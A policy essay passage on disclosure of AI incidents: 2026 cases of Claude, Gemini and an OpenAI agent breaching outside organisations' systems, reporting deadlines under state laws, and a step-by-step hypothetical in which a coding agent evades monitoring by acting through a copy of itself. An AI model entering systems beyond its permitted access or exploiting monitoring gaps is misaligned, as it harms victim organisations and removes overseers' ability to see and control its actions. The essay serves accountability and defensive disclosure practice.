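That difference matters for several incidents in 2026 in which AI models got into other organisations' systems. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Google confirmed a May breach only after a press report, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. OpenAI learned in August that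 one of its agents had gained access to an Australian Medicare portal, and told Australia on 10 September. In October, a Straits Times headline described the company as "contrite" at an Australian inquiry.

Anthropic described its own failure before a journalist did, a chance that Google lost. Anthropic still faced some consequences, as it should have. In August, the company raised its own rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

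OpenAI delayed for 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August it found out. That is far longer than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow for critical incidents, and possibly longer than California's 15 days. But under these laws, a developer could reasonably decide that it didn't have to report a model that broke into three companies. A breach that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its own developer in the way the fourth definition describes.

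We can't tell from this comparison whether speaking first earned Anthropic more trust. The three cases differed in severity and in whose systems the models entered, and the attack on Hugging Face had already drawn attention to such breaches when Anthropic made its announcement. The delays also have different starting points. OpenAI's runs from when the company discovered the breach, while the others run from April and May, when those breaches began or took place. The longer delays may therefore include time before anyone noticed the breach, and slow detection is a different fault from slow disclosure.

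Incidents are also a poor guide to how companies treat residual risks, because a breach has a victim who may find traces of it and go to the press. People outside the company may never learn of a weakness that has not yet caused harm, so the developer risks less by keeping quiet about it. An organisation whose systems a model entered also cares less about when the public finds out than about how soon someone tells it to change its passwords.

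### One weakness, step by step

Suppose a large developer uses a coding agent internally and sells it to 200 companies. On 1 March 2027, its staff discover that monitoring software bought from another firm doesn't record commands the agent runs through a second copy of itself. About 15% of the agent's commands have gone unrecorded since January. In its latest transparency report, the developer claims to monitor everything the agent does. An outside reviewer is halfway through checking a safety claim that relies on complete monitoring. The vendor needs three weeks to fix the software.

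1. **Look for harm.** The developer searches its network logs, which would show some of the missing activity. If the agent had entered another organisation's systems, the developer would tell that organisation at once and check whether any of the legal deadlines applied. It finds nothing, but the logs are incomplete, so it records the answer as "no harm found" and not as "no harm".

2. **Reduce the danger.** On 1 March, it stops the agent from starting copies of itself, both for its own staff and, by default, for customers. This protects customers who never read warnings.

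3. **Tell the firm that can repair the fault.** The software firm gets the full technical details that day, because its other clients may have the same gap. They agree on 22 March for the repair.

4. **Tell anyone who is relying on a false statement.** The reviewer also gets the full details on 1 March, since its verdict could be wrong without them. If the developer waited until the repair was ready, the reviewer might spend three weeks building on a fact that the developer knew was false.

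5. **Check the law.** A gap in monitoring is not a critical safety incident by itself. The developer should still include it in its next assessment of the risks from internal use, and it can't keep claiming to monitor everything. The laws don't expressly order it to correct a statement that was reasonable when made, but leaving the old report on its website unchanged would be a bad gamble.

6. **Tell customers, then the public.** On 2 March, customers learn that they should keep the feature off, and that they may need to check what the agent did while nobody was recording it. The next day, the developer corrects its transparency report: its monitoring has missed about 15% of the agent's commands since January. Neither notice names the software or explains how to avoid being recorded. Those details would fail the misuse test until the repair is in place, because an attacker could use them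 and a customer has no need of them.

7. **Set a date that somebody else can enforce.** The developer promises to publish the technical details on 21 April, 30 days after the planned repair, and gives the reviewer the right to describe the weakness publicly if it doesn't.

If the repair fails, the developer keeps the feature off and publishes what it can on 21 April, leaving out the method. If a customer asks for the feature back before then, the developer would first have to write a new residual-risk entry with an estimate of what could go unrecorded and the name of the person who accepts the risk.
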